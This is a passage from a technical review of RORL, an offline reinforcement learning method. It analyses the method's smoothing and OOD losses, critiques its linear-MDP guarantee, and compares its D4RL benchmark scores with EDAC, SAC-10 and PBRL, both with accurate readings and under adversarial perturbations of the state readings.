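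Yang and colleagues also tried using the ensemble's lowest estimate as the target. In the four-network example, every Q-function would then aim for 48, so the top one would drop by 6 and the bottom one wouldn't move. This version has fewer settings and did comparably well on hopper-medium-expert, but it greatly overestimated values on walker2d-random and underestimated them on hopper-medium and walker2d-medium. Taking the minimum of ten networks gives a fixed degree of pessimism, whereas λ can vary from task to task.

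### How strong the two forces are

RORL weights the value-smoothing loss by β_Q = 0.0001 and the OOD loss by β_ood = 0.1 or 0.5 (or zero on halfcheetah). The ledge example illustrates the effect of these weights. Before smoothing, the ensemble's estimates at 1.1 had a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20. Suppose one Q-function's estimate is exactly 40, and the policy's action at 1.1 is to stand still, which is also the action in the data at the edge. Both losses then concern the same action.

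The smoothing loss pulls the estimate up with a slope of 2 × 0.0001 × 0.2 × 50 = 0.002. With β_ood = 0.5 and λ = 1, the OOD loss pushes it down with a slope of 2 × 0.5 × 1 × 20 = 20, which is ten thousand times as strong. If λ drops to 0.1, the OOD loss is still a thousand times as strong.

Yang and colleagues present the OOD loss as the remedy for overestimation that smoothing causes. At these weights, a far weaker push would cancel the direct effect of value smoothing. The calculation ignores the parameters that a network shares between inputs, so it doesn't measure what happens in the trained agents. Still, like PBRL's penalty, the OOD loss probably mostly corrects errors that the Q-functions would make at unfamiliar pairs even without smoothing. Comparing SAC-10's estimated values with and without the two smoothing penalties, and with no OOD loss in either case, would help settle this.

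The slope formula contains β_ood and λ only as a product, so β_ood = 0.5 with λ = 2 has the same effect as β_ood = 1 with λ = 1. Someone tuning the method could therefore fix one and adjust the other.

### The policy penalty

The policy minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\Big[-\min_{j}Q_j(s,a)+\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)+\beta_P\max_{\hat{s}\in B_\epsilon(s)}D_J\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid\hat{s})\big)\Big]$$

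The first two terms are SAC-N's policy objective with the sign reversed. The third smooths the policy by penalising the same Jeffreys divergence D_J that the action-difference attack maximises. This term is symmetric because neither increasing nor decreasing torque is generally safer.

The first term is measured in units of future reward, so β_P sets how much estimated value it takes to offset one unit of divergence. As shown earlier, moving a mean torque from 0.3 to 0.5 with σ = 0.1 gives a divergence of 2. On walker2d in the clean tests, β_P is 1, so this change carries a penalty of two points of estimated value. If these were the torques for the firm and gentle pushes in the earlier example, the penalty would outweigh the one-point difference between the pushes. On hopper, β_P is 0.1 and the penalty is 0.2 points, so the policy could still switch between pushes. Even two points is small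 compared with the value of a walker that matches the expert, which earns about 4.6 points per step, or a discounted value of about 460 at γ = 0.99.

The policy learns to choose actions using Q-values at recorded states, and the penalty trains it to choose similar actions at neighbouring states *ŝ*. None of the terms evaluates a Q-function at *ŝ*.

The OOD loss can therefore affect the policy only indirectly. Lowering Q(*ŝ*, *â*) also lowers Q(*s*, *â*), because the network gives similar outputs for such similar inputs, and the policy then moves away from *â* at *s*. With a tiny box, this is nearly what PBRL does. But the displacement seems to matter, since Yang and colleagues found clearly worse results on walker2d-medium when they shrank the box of the OOD loss to a point. It isn't obvious from the equations how a displacement of about 1% of a reading's standard deviation has this effect.

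### Random samples instead of gradients

Both smoothing losses contain a maximum over a box, which cannot be computed exactly. SR²L approximates the maximum with ten gradient steps. RORL draws *n* random points from the box and keeps the one with the largest loss, where *n* is 20 for most datasets and 10 for four of the halfcheetah datasets.

This is a weak search. In the rough model used earlier for the attacks, the effect is a weighted sum of the perturbations to 17 readings, and the best of 20 random perturbations reaches only about 30% of the largest possible change.

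Yang and colleagues nevertheless got very similar results when they replaced sampling with gradient search. The gradient version was slightly better on halfcheetah-medium and slightly worse on walker2d-medium. They suggest that long training narrows the gap, which is plausible given how many samples it uses. Over three million steps with batches of 256 transitions, training visits each state in a million-transition dataset about 768 times. With 20 samples per visit, it tries more than 15,000 perturbations around each recorded state.

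Random perturbations can also replace worst-case ones in training. In the same rough model, the average squared change under random perturbations is ε²/3 times the sum of the squared weights. Reducing that average means reducing the weights, which reduces the worst case too. This holds only while the network is roughly linear inside the box, so sampling probably works less well with large boxes. The argument also applies only to training. An attacker facing a finished policy has one chance at each state, and gradient steps help a lot there.

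RORL keeps the worst of the *n* samples rather than averaging over them, because this takes no more computation and was more robust at large attack radii on walker2d-medium. Using more samples also improved robustness, although RORL performed much better than SAC-10 under attack even with a single sample.

### Radii and other settings

Each of the three added losses has its own perturbation radius: ε_Q for value smoothing, ε_P for policy smoothing and ε_ood for the OOD loss. RORL first scales each state dimension to a standard deviation of one over the dataset, so a radius of 0.01 lets each dimension move by up to 1% of its original standard deviation.

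Yang and colleagues trained separate agents for clean tests, where the readings are accurate, and for attack tests. These are their settings for the medium datasets:

| Dataset | Test | ε_Q | ε_P | ε_ood | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | clean | 0.001 | 0.001 | no OOD loss | – |
| hopper-medium | clean | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 2, falling to 0.1 |
| walker2d-medium | clean | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 throughout |
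| halfcheetah-medium | attack | 0.03 | 0.05 | no OOD loss | – |
| hopper-medium | attack | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 2, falling to 0.1 |
| walker2d-medium | attack | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 1, falling to 0.1 |

Radii run from 0.001 to 0.01 in the clean tests and from 0.01 to 0.07 in the attack tests. (The conference version of the paper lists attack-test radii as low as 0.005.) Separate radii let the policy be smoothed over a wider region than the Q-functions. In the attack settings for halfcheetah and walker2d, ε_P is about twice ε_Q. This makes sense if a deployed agent's protection comes from policy smoothing, while smoothing values over a wide region risks blurring a real drop such as the ledge.

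RORL's clean scores and its scores under attack generally come from differently trained agents. Its best clean score on walker2d-medium and its best result under attack may therefore not belong to the same policy.

λ usually starts high and falls during training, like the matching weight in PBRL. If the push stayed at its initial strength, it could drive the whole value function below zero. The usual pace is one millionth per step, so on hopper-medium λ takes 1.9 million of the three million steps to get from 2 to 0.1.

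The amount of pessimism needed varies widely between datasets. λ falls from 4 to 1 on hopper-expert, and from 0.1 to zero on hopper-medium-replay. An and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the number of networks that SAC-N needed. Expert datasets cover a narrow range of behaviour, which leaves more room for extrapolation. On hopper-medium-replay, λ reaches zero after 100,000 steps, so RORL is just SAC-10 with smoothing for the remaining 97% of training.

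On halfcheetah, RORL is SAC-10 with smoothing from the start. Yang and colleagues switched the OOD loss off there because ten Q-functions already gave enough pessimism. Halfcheetah may also tolerate errors better because its episodes never end early, so its value function has no sudden drop where a fall would stop all further reward. RORL's halfcheetah results are therefore evidence about smoothing with an ordinary ensemble, and can't support the idea that smoothing needs an extra penalty on perturbed states.

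RORL adds eleven hyperparameters to SAC-10: three weights, three radii, τ, *n*, and the initial value, final value and rate of change of λ. Only β_Q and τ are the same for every walking-robot dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a lot to tune, and advise starting with the OOD loss, then policy smoothing, then value smoothing. Tuning this way requires a simulator, as does choosing *N* for SAC-N.

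Other tasks required larger changes. For AntMaze, Yang and colleagues dropped value smoothing and gave each Q-function its own target, as Ghasemipour and colleagues recommend. They also added a term that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions for at least the first 50,000 steps.

### A thin shell around the data

The boxes are very small compared with the space of possible readings. For a walker with 17 readings, a random point in a box of radius ε is typically ε√(17/3), or about 2.4ε, from the recorded state. That distance is 0.024 when ε_ood is 0.01 and 0.07 when it is 0.03. Two states picked at random from the dataset are typically √34, or about 5.8, apart on the same scale. The OOD loss covers only a small region around each recorded state and does not apply directly to states further out. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limited coverage in their analysis of the method.

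The ordinary training targets use only recorded states, so this limit matters less during training than after deployment. If a push or a patch of ice puts the robot in a state unlike any in the data, RORL has not specifically trained it for that state, and the policy has to extrapolate.

False readings can also land outside the shell. The attack tests used radii of up to 0.3, which is over four times the policy smoothing radius on walker2d and thirty times the radius on hopper. Any robustness RORL has at such distances must come from smoothness that extends beyond the region where training enforced it. Smoothness can extend this way because the networks use ReLU activations. These make the outputs piecewise linear before any final squashing, so a gentle slope at a recorded state continues until the next kink. But the losses don't control where the kinks are, and the slope beyond one could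 be steep.

### Computing cost

Yang and colleagues timed the methods on hopper-medium with one V100 graphics card. The last column gives their figures scaled up to the full three million steps.

| Method | Seconds per 1,000 steps | Memory (GB) | Hours for 3 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-10 | 12.7 | 1.3 | 10.6 |
| EDAC | 17.9 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| RORL | 29.6 | 2.1 | 24.6 |
| CQL | 32.4 | 1.4 | 27.0 |
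| PBRL | 103.0 | 1.8 | 85.8 |

RORL takes 2.3 times as long to run as SAC-10, but the increase in computation is much larger. With 20 samples per state, a batch of 256 transitions produces 5,120 perturbed states. Passing them through ten Q-functions takes 51,200 evaluations for value smoothing and another 51,200 for the OOD loss. SAC-10 needs only 2,560 to evaluate the recorded pairs. A graphics card can do most of this work in parallel, which keeps the running time down.

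Parallel code also explains much of why RORL runs faster than PBRL, even though PBRL has the same number of networks and no perturbed states to process. In their own timings, Bai and colleagues found that PBRL took 1.7 times as long as CQL, versus 3.2 times here, so the speed comparison depends heavily on the code and the machine.

The version with gradient search took 72.7 seconds per 1,000 steps, even though it used gradient search only half the time. If the other half ran at the usual 29.6 seconds per 1,000 steps, using gradient search throughout would take about 116 seconds per 1,000 steps, or about four days for a full run.

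Yang and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that searching for bad perturbations slows training. Value smoothing is the slowest of the three additions and contributes the least to robustness on walker2d-medium. They suggest that users short of time or memory leave it out and sample fewer perturbed states. The trained policy runs as fast as one from SAC-10 because the added losses apply only during training.

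## What RORL's theoretical guarantee covers

In a simplified setting, Yang and colleagues derive an upper bound on RORL's *suboptimality*, the gap between the best policy's return and the learned policy's. They conclude that this bound is tighter than PBRL's. The analysis covers value smoothing and the OOD loss but not policy smoothing.

### Counting data by direction

The guarantee assumes a *linear MDP*, in which a known *feature map* φ(*s*, *a*) turns each state-action pair into a list of *d* numbers. The expected reward and the probability of each next state are weighted sums of those numbers. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2019) shows that every policy's Q-function is then a weighted sum too, so Q(*s*, *a*) = φ(*s*, *a*)ᵀ*w* for some list of weights *w*. Q-values can therefore be learned by linear regression.

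Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analysed a pessimistic algorithm for this model. An episode has a fixed number of steps, *T*, and the algorithm works backwards from the last one. At each step it fits *w* to the recorded rewards plus the estimated values of the next states. It then subtracts a penalty from every estimate and picks the action with the highest remaining value. The penalty is

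$$\Gamma(s,a)=\beta\left[\phi(s,a)^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)\right]^{1/2},\qquad \Lambda=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\phi(s_i,a_i)\,\phi(s_i,a_i)^{\top}+\lambda I$$

The matrix Λ measures how much data there is in each direction of feature space. Suppose there are two features, and the dataset has 100 pairs with features (1, 0) and four with (0, 1). If we ignore the small λ, Λ has 100 and 4 on its diagonal, so the penalty is β/√100 = 0.1β for a pair of the common kind and β/√4 = 0.5β for a pair of the rare kind. The term λI, called a *ridge*, acts like a few imaginary observations in every direction and keeps the penalty finite in directions with no data.

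The multiplier β has to be large enough that, with high probability, the penalty is at least as large as the estimation error at every state-action pair. Jin and colleagues proved that the suboptimality is then at most

$$2\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\Gamma(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where π* is the best policy. Only the pairs that π* visits matter, so gaps elsewhere in the data cost nothing. (Yang and colleagues print the bound without the 2, which doesn't affect their comparison.)

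A standard result in regression is that, if the noise is Gaussian, the square-root term in the penalty is the standard deviation of the value estimate across plausible weights. Bai and colleagues therefore treat the disagreement among the Q-functions in PBRL's ensemble as an estimate of this penalty.

### What the smoothing loss adds

PBRL has no ridge. Its matrix has one part from the recorded pairs, Λ_in, and one from the OOD samples, Λ_ood, which takes over the ridge's job. RORL's smoothing loss adds a third part. For a linear Q-function, the loss at a perturbed state is

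$$\big(Q(\hat{s},a)-Q(s,a)\big)^2=\big(z^{\top}w-0\big)^2,\qquad z=\phi(\hat{s},a)-\phi(s,a)$$

This is the ordinary squared error for a data point with features *z* and a target of zero. In effect, the regression receives an extra observation that moving from *s* to *ŝ* leaves the value unchanged. Averaging over the perturbed states around each recorded one gives

$$\Lambda_{\text{RORL}}=\Lambda_{\text{in}}+\Lambda_{\text{ood}}+\Lambda_{\text{smooth}},\qquad \Lambda_{\text{smooth}}=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\operatorname{mean}_{\hat{s}}\left[z_i z_i^{\top}\right]$$

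For any vector *y*, the product *y*ᵀΛ_smooth*y* is a sum of squares of the form (*z*ᵀ*y*)², so it can't be negative. It is zero only if *y* is perpendicular to every feature difference *z*. If the feature differences span the whole space, only the zero vector meets this condition. The paper's first theorem is that the matrix is then *positive definite*, meaning it adds something in every direction.

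A larger Λ has a smaller inverse, so it gives a smaller penalty. Suppose there is a single feature, equal to 1, and smoothing raises Λ from PBRL's 5 to 6. The penalty then drops from β/√5 = 0.447β to β/√6 = 0.408β. Yang and colleagues apply the matrix version of this step to every state-action pair the best policy visits, so the penalties sum to less for RORL than for PBRL.

### Smoothing as ridge regression

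The paper works out one special case, in which the features are just the state's readings. An error drawn uniformly between −ε and ε has variance ε²/3, so with *m* recorded transitions the added matrix is about (*m*ε²/3)I. That is a ridge. (These features ignore the action, so every action has the same value and there is nothing to control. The case is only an illustration.)

The theory gives the smoothing loss a weight of 1, whereas RORL uses 0.0001. For a million transitions, the formula gives these ridges at the radii Yang and colleagues used:

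| Dataset and test | ε_Q | Ridge at weight 1 | Ridge at weight 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium, clean | 0.001 | 0.33 | 0.00003 |
| hopper-medium, clean | 0.005 | 8.3 | 0.0008 |
| walker2d-medium, clean | 0.01 | 33 | 0.0033 |
| walker2d-medium, attack | 0.03 | 300 | 0.03 |

The recorded data contribute about 1,000,000 to Λ for each normalised reading, so adding 33 reduces the penalty by less than 0.002%. The added 33 matters only in directions where the data hardly vary. If Λ is only 10 for some combination of readings, adding 33 cuts that combination's penalty by about half.

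A ridge, however, contains no information about the task. It makes estimates less variable by pulling them towards zero, which introduces error. Suppose the true weight in the single-feature example is 60 and the five recorded values are exact. Smoothing changes the estimate from 60 to 5 × 60/6 = 50. This shrinks the penalty by 0.039β but puts the estimate off by 10, so the guarantee improves only if β is above about 257.

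For example, multiplying the smoothing loss by a million raises the ridge from 33 to 33 million. The penalty in a typical direction then falls to about a sixth of its old size, and by the paper's reasoning the bound tightens accordingly, even though there is no new data and the estimated weights shrink to 3% of their true values.

Jin and colleagues do charge for the ridge. In a version of their algorithm that splits the data between steps, the multiplier is proportional to

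$$T\left(\sqrt{\lambda}+\sqrt{d\,\log(KT/\xi)}\right)$$

where *K* is the number of recorded episodes and ξ is the allowed probability of failure. Take 17 features, a million episodes of 1,000 steps and ξ = 0.01. Raising the ridge from 1 to 33 then increases the multiplier by 22%. The bound gets worse in well-covered directions and still improves in the thinly covered one, where the penalty falls by about 40% overall. Yang and colleagues keep the same β for RORL and PBRL, so their comparison includes the gain and leaves out the cost.

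Bai and colleagues also tried replacing PBRL's OOD sampling with a ridge penalty, and it failed. In the linear model, however, a ridge penalty and well-spread OOD samples have the same effect. If their effects differ this much in neural networks, a result from the linear model is weak evidence about what smoothing does there.

### The bias that the proof sets to zero

Yang and colleagues' proof does contain this bias. It splits the estimation error into a part from noise in the recorded targets, a part from errors in the OOD targets, and a part from smoothing. The smoothing part depends on the differences

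$$\mathcal{T}V(\hat{s},a)-\mathcal{T}V(s,a)$$

where 𝒯V(*s*, *a*) is the *backed-up value*: the true expected reward for the action plus the estimated value of wherever it really leads. The proof says that these differences are about zero because training enforces smoothness on the value function, and so drops the term.

Smoothing the learned value function does not guarantee that the backed-up values are smooth, because training does not change the rewards or the physics. If one step takes a robot along a ledge and the same step from slightly further on takes it over the edge, the backed-up values differ sharply however smooth the estimates are.

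The ledge from the earlier example fits the linear model if we reduce it to two cells and one action, standing still. Cell A is the last safe position, with a true value of 90. Cell B is just past the edge, with a true value of 10. Each cell has its own feature. The data contain A *n* times and never contain B, and half of the perturbed states drawn around A land on B. Leaving OOD samples out, the penalties are:

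| | Penalty at A | Penalty at B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data only | β/√*n* | infinite |
| With smoothing | β/√*n* | β√(3/*n*) |

The penalty at B is 0.173β with 100 recordings of A and 0.0173β with 10,000. The estimate at B is 90 in both cases because only the smoothing loss determines it, so the error stays at 80. For any fixed β, enough recordings of A make the penalty at B smaller than the error there, which makes the guarantee false.

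In the linear theory, the drop in uncertainty at B tightens the bound. With ensembles, the same loss of disagreement makes smoothing risky, because disagreement on the ledge would have been a sign that the dataset doesn't cover it.

### Targets that the algorithm does not have

The proof assumes that each OOD sample has the correct target, 𝒯V(*ŝ*, *â*), which removes the error from these samples. Bai and colleagues make the same assumption for PBRL and acknowledge that this target cannot be obtained in practice, because the data contain no reward or next state for these pairs. RORL instead uses its own lowered estimates as targets.

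The assumption matters because Λ counts OOD samples the same way as observed data. A hundred OOD samples at one state-action pair reduce its penalty to 0.1β, just as a hundred observed transitions would. The proof treats the targets for these samples as correct, although the algorithm uses the samples only to lower uncertain value estimates.

### The comparison with PBRL

To show that RORL's penalty is strictly smaller than PBRL's, Yang and colleagues assume that PBRL's matrix is positive definite. Earlier in the paper, they say that nobody can guarantee this, since the data and the small boxes around them cover only part of the space, and they present smoothing as the solution. Without the assumption, PBRL's penalty can be infinite for some pairs, as at cell B, so any finite penalty is smaller. But an ordinary ridge of any size would also make PBRL's penalty finite.

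The matrix labeled as PBRL's in the RORL proof isn't exactly PBRL's either, because its OOD samples come from perturbed states. The proof actually compares RORL with and without its smoothing loss. *Towards Robust Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty and Smoothness* (2023), which reuses the analysis, describes its own comparison the same way.

### The spanning condition

The first theorem has its own, repairable problem, which is that its condition cannot hold in a linear MDP if the perturbed states are genuine states of the MDP. The condition requires the feature differences *z* = φ(*ŝ*, *a*) − φ(*s*, *a*) to span the whole space. From any state-action pair, the probabilities of all possible next states add up to 1. In a linear MDP each probability is a weighted sum of the features, so their total is too, and there is a fixed vector *v* with φ(*s*, *a*)ᵀ*v* = 1 for every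 pair. Subtracting this equation at *s* from the same equation at *ŝ* gives *z*ᵀ*v* = 0. Every feature difference is therefore at right angles to *v*, so the differences cannot span the space.

The features of the recorded pairs have a component along *v*, so the combined matrix is positive definite if the differences span the other *d* − 1 dimensions. The strict inequality then holds except when a pair's features equal the average over the data and OOD samples, in which case smoothing does not reduce the penalty. Cell A is such a pair, which is why its penalty stayed at β/√*n*.

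Yang and colleagues argue that the condition generally holds for neural networks because their features are random and nonlinear enough. The theorem requires a single recorded state whose perturbations span the feature space. RORL's Q-networks have 256 units in their last hidden layer, the natural choice of features, but RORL draws at most 20 perturbed states at a time, which can span at most 20 dimensions. Drawing more would help only up to a point, because inside a small box where the network is linear, perturbing a state of 17 readings changes the features in at most 17 directions. Pooling the feature differences from many recorded states makes the condition much more plausible, and the proof would work equally well.

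### A version that holds

We can keep the smoothing bias in the calculation instead of setting it to zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is never larger than the square-root term in the penalty multiplied by

$$b=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\operatorname{mean}_{\hat{s}}\Big[\big(\mathcal{T}V(\hat{s},a_i)-\mathcal{T}V(s_i,a_i)\big)^2\Big]}$$

Replacing β with β + *b* therefore gives a valid penalty, if the OOD targets are still assumed correct. The quantity under the root is the smoothing loss of the true backed-up values, summed over the dataset. At cell B, the extra term is about 98 for any *n*, which exceeds the error of 80.

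Smoothing improves this guarantee when it shrinks the square-root term by a larger factor than it raises the multiplier. That happens where data are sparse in some direction and the true values barely change within the boxes. Many tasks may meet these conditions in most states, where smoothing is a sensible way to share information between neighbours. The conditions fail near falls and collisions. An offline agent can't check whether they hold, because *b* depends on rewards and transitions missing from the data.

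Even a fully repaired bound would be of little use for the D4RL robots. The theory sets β on the order of *T*√*d* log(*T*/ξ). With 1,000 steps, 17 features, ξ = 0.01 and the unspecified constant set to 1, β is about 47,000. If the data had a million transitions for every step, all pointing in the direction the best policy needs, each penalty would still be about 47, while rewards in this theory are at most 1 per step.

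### No attacker in the bound

Both returns in the suboptimality gap are for policies that observe the state accurately. The bound contains no attack radius, and the policy in the analysis picks the action with the highest pessimistic value, even if that choice changes abruptly between neighbouring states. The results extend earlier theory about learning from limited data, although Yang and colleagues describe them as robust extensions.

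Zhang and colleagues bound the value a policy loses under attack, which RORL's guarantee does not cover. In principle, subtracting both bounds from the best policy's return would give a guarantee for an attacked offline agent, but with realistic numbers each bound can exceed the largest possible loss.

### Later theory

*Towards Robust Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty and Smoothness* applies the same three-part matrix to agents that train offline and then continue learning online. It uses the extra term to argue that its method, RO2O, is robust to *distribution shift*, the change in the states an agent meets when it starts exploring. The proof again assumes that the matrix without smoothing is positive definite, and the paper gives no bound under attack. According to a second theorem, online experience tightens the bound further. This result has a sounder basis because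 the new transitions include real rewards and next states.

Theory is more developed for corrupted training data, which is a different problem from false state readings. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) gives a bound for linear MDPs in which corruption adds a term of order *d*ζ/*n*, where ζ measures the total corruption and *n* is the amount of data. If ζ grows no faster than √*n*, the bound shrinks at the same rate as with clean data. A lower bound shows that the corruption term is close to the best possible.

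A guarantee for RORL's problem would have to bound the return of a policy learned from a fixed dataset when an attacker perturbs its observations. Neither RORL's analysis nor RO2O's does this. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* cites offline methods from 2022 and 2024 that handle perturbed dynamics or inputs, but its own method is for agents that keep collecting data.

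## RORL against EDAC and SAC-10 on benchmark tasks

No theorem covers RORL under attack, so the evidence for it comes from experiments. Yang and colleagues tested it on ordinary benchmark tasks with accurate readings, and in tests where an attacker perturbs the readings. In both, they compared it mainly with EDAC and SAC-10.

### Scores with accurate readings

With ten Q-networks, RORL averages 85.7 over 15 walking datasets and four seeds. EDAC's published results average 82.9, with ten networks on halfcheetah and walker2d and 50 on hopper. When Yang and colleagues ran EDAC with ten networks on every dataset, it averaged 71.2. SAC-10 averaged 50.8. The table splits these averages by robot and adds An and colleagues' published scores for SAC-N, which used up to 500 networks.

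| Method | Halfcheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | All 15 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORL | 74.0 | 92.9 | 90.2 | 85.7 |
| EDAC, as published | 73.7 | 89.7 | 85.2 | 82.9 |
| SAC-N, as published | 74.3 | 90.8 | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| EDAC, ten networks | 69.8 | 71.7 | 72.3 | 71.2 |
| SAC-10 | 73.8 | 27.4 | 51.1 | 50.8 |

RORL beats the published EDAC scores on 14 of the 15 datasets, mostly by small margins. Its largest lead is on walker2d-medium, 102.4 to 92.5. About a quarter of the total lead comes from hopper-random and walker2d-random, where RORL scores 31.4 and 21.4. Full-size SAC-N had already scored 31.3 and 21.7 on those two, so RORL's only improvement over SAC-N there is a smaller ensemble. Taking the better of the published EDAC and SAC-N scores on each dataset gives an average of 84.2, 1.5 points below RORL's. Choosing the better score afterwards favors the older methods slightly, but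 Yang and colleagues also chose RORL's settings separately for each dataset.

The lead over ten-network EDAC is much bigger, at 14.5 points, but the small number of networks can explain only part of it. Hopper is the one robot on which the published EDAC used more than ten, and it accounts for about half of EDAC's drop from 82.9 to 71.2. Most of the rest comes from halfcheetah-random, where the score fell from 28.4 to 13.4, and walker2d-expert, where it fell from 115.1 to 57.8. The published ensembles already had ten networks on both datasets. On halfcheetah-random the likely cause is the diversity weight η, which An and colleagues set to 0 and Yang and colleagues set to 1. The new runs also normalised the readings. On walker2d-expert the standard deviation over four seeds was 55.7, about what would result if two runs reached 115 and the other two failed completely.

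Smoothing seems to do little for clean scores. On halfcheetah, where RORL is SAC-10 plus smoothing, RORL averages 74.0 and SAC-10 averages 73.8. On hopper-medium-replay, where the OOD loss fades out early in training, RORL scores 102.8 and SAC-10 scores 102.9. RORL outperforms SAC-10 on the datasets where ten networks are not pessimistic enough on their own, which suggests that most of the improvement comes from the OOD loss.

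A test on walker2d-medium supports this. When Yang and colleagues removed the OOD loss, the clean score fell almost to the level of plain SAC-N, a bigger drop than from removing either smoothing penalty. Value smoothing helped stabilise training when τ, which sets its asymmetry, was 0.2, but with τ at 0, 0.5 or 1, RORL did worse than with no value smoothing.

### The robot hand and the mazes

Results outside the walking tasks are mixed. In D4RL's Adroit tasks, a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom turns a pen, hammers a nail, opens a door or moves a ball. Each task has three datasets: human demonstrations, a "cloned" set that mixes demonstrations with a policy trained to copy them, and expert data. On six of the 12 combinations no method reached a score of 11. These are the other six, averaged over three seeds:

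| Dataset | RORL | EDAC | PBRL | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pen-human | 33.7 | 52.1 | 35.4 | 34.4 |
| pen-cloned | 35.7 | 68.2 | 74.9 | 56.9 |
| pen-expert | 130.3 | 122.8 | 137.7 | 85.1 |
| hammer-expert | 132.2 | 0.2 | 127.5 | 125.6 |
| door-expert | 104.9 | −0.3 | 95.7 | 34.9 |
| relocate-expert | 47.8 | −0.3 | 84.5 | 101.3 |

Across all 12 tasks, RORL averages 41.0, PBRL 46.8 and EDAC 22.0. RORL's OOD loss comes from PBRL, an older method, which RORL beat by 11 points on the walking tasks but trails here. On relocate-expert, copying the expert scores twice as high as RORL.

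EDAC's average is lowered by three expert datasets on which it scored about zero. An and colleagues tested EDAC only on the human and cloned data, so those zeros come from someone else's runs and may be partly due to poor settings. On the human and cloned pen data, EDAC is clearly better than RORL.

RORL averaged 65.1 on six AntMaze datasets, against 63.0 for IQL and 50.6 for CQL. It did very well in the smallest maze (96.7 and 90.7) and poorly in the largest (16.3 and 41.0, where IQL scored 39.6 and 47.5). These runs used a heavily modified RORL, with no value smoothing and with separate targets taken from MSG. The comparison left out EDAC, SAC-N and MSG itself, which had scored 72.6 on one of the large mazes.

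### Scores under attack

For the attack tests, Yang and colleagues used the medium dataset for each robot and retrained RORL with larger smoothing radii. They then attacked RORL, EDAC and SAC-10, all with ten networks and normalised readings, at attack radii from 0 to 0.3. At 0.3, every reading can be off by 30% of its standard deviation. They used five attacks: random noise, and zeroth-order and mixed-order versions of the action-difference and min-Q attacks. Each result is an average over four seeds, with ten episodes per seed.

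To reduce each curve to one number they defined the *robust score*, the plain average of the normalised scores R₁, …, R_N at N increasing radii. A weighted version counts larger radii more heavily:

$$\text{robust}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_i,\qquad \text{weighted robust}=\frac{2}{N(N+1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N} i\,R_i$$

An agent that scores 90, 60 and 30 at three radii has a robust score of 60 and a weighted score of (90 + 120 + 90)/6 = 50. An agent that scores 60 at all three gets 60 on both. The robust score is therefore the same for a good but fragile agent and a mediocre but steady one, while the weighted score is higher for the steady agent.

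| Dataset | Method | Random noise | Strongest attack | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | RORL | 58.6 | 28.2 | 43.6 |
| | EDAC | 59.2 | 25.0 | 40.0 |
| | SAC-10 | 60.1 | 25.7 | 41.1 |
| walker2d-medium | RORL | 94.1 | 43.3 | 71.2 |
| | EDAC | 95.1 | 35.9 | 59.7 |
| | SAC-10 | 48.2 | 18.5 | 31.2 |
| hopper-medium | RORL | 84.8 | 34.7 | 60.7 |
| | EDAC | 72.2 | 23.7 | 49.9 |
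| | SAC-10 | 0.79 | 1.36 | 0.95 |

The strongest attack here is min-Q with mixed-order search. RORL has the best average on every robot. It leads EDAC by about 11 points on walker2d and hopper, but leads SAC-10 by only 2.5 on halfcheetah. With the weighted score, its lead over EDAC grows from 11.5 to 16.0 points on walker2d and stays at about 11 on hopper.

The ranking is different under random noise. EDAC and SAC-10 both do slightly better than RORL on halfcheetah, and EDAC does slightly better on walker2d. Someone worried only about moderately noisy sensors would have no reason to prefer RORL on those two robots. On hopper, however, RORL leads EDAC by 12.6 points.

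On walker2d, RORL's plain and weighted scores under random noise are both 94.1, so this agent's performance hardly changes with the radius and is about 94 when its readings are accurate. The RORL agent that Yang and colleagues trained for the clean tests scored 102.4 on the same dataset, so training for larger errors seems to have lowered the score on accurate readings by about eight points. That would put the attack-trained agent about level with EDAC when neither is under attack.

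RORL also loses much of its score under the strongest attack. Its robust score on walker2d drops from 94.1 under random noise to 43.3, and its weighted score is 26.7. Assuming that the score never rises with the radius, these two averages imply that it has fallen to about 20 or less at a radius of 0.3. The weighted scores on halfcheetah and hopper are even lower, at 17.7 and 21.1. The description "considerably robust" in the paper's abstract is fair as a comparison with EDAC, but RORL does not withstand the attack on walker2d if it keeps only a fifth of its score.

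RORL's lead over EDAC on walker2d depends heavily on the kind of attack. It is 22.7 and 19.7 points under the two action-difference attacks, but only 8.9 and 7.4 under the two min-Q attacks. Nearly three quarters of the average lead therefore comes from attacks that maximise the same divergence RORL's policy penalty trains it to reduce. On hopper the lead is much more even, between 8 and 13 points for all five attacks.

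### What each part of RORL contributes

Yang and colleagues removed RORL's components one at a time on walker2d-medium and attacked the resulting agents. The last column below divides the average by the random-noise score. Random noise barely affects the full RORL agent on this robot, so its random-noise score roughly shows how well it walks with accurate readings. I assume the same for the other versions.

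| Version | Random noise | Strongest attack | Average of five | Average as share of random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORL | 94.1 | 43.3 | 71.2 | 76% |
| no value smoothing | 92.7 | 40.2 | 68.7 | 74% |
| no policy smoothing | 92.8 | 39.3 | 65.3 | 70% |
| OOD loss only at unperturbed states | 74.1 | 26.9 | 52.4 | 71% |
| no OOD loss | 68.4 | 22.0 | 45.2 | 66% |
| SAC-10 | 48.2 | 18.5 | 31.2 | 65% |

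Yang and colleagues conclude that the OOD loss matters most, followed by its use of perturbed states, policy smoothing, and value smoothing. This ranking is correct for the total score, but removing the OOD loss also lowers the score under noise alone by 26 points, so the agent walks worse even without a stronger attack.
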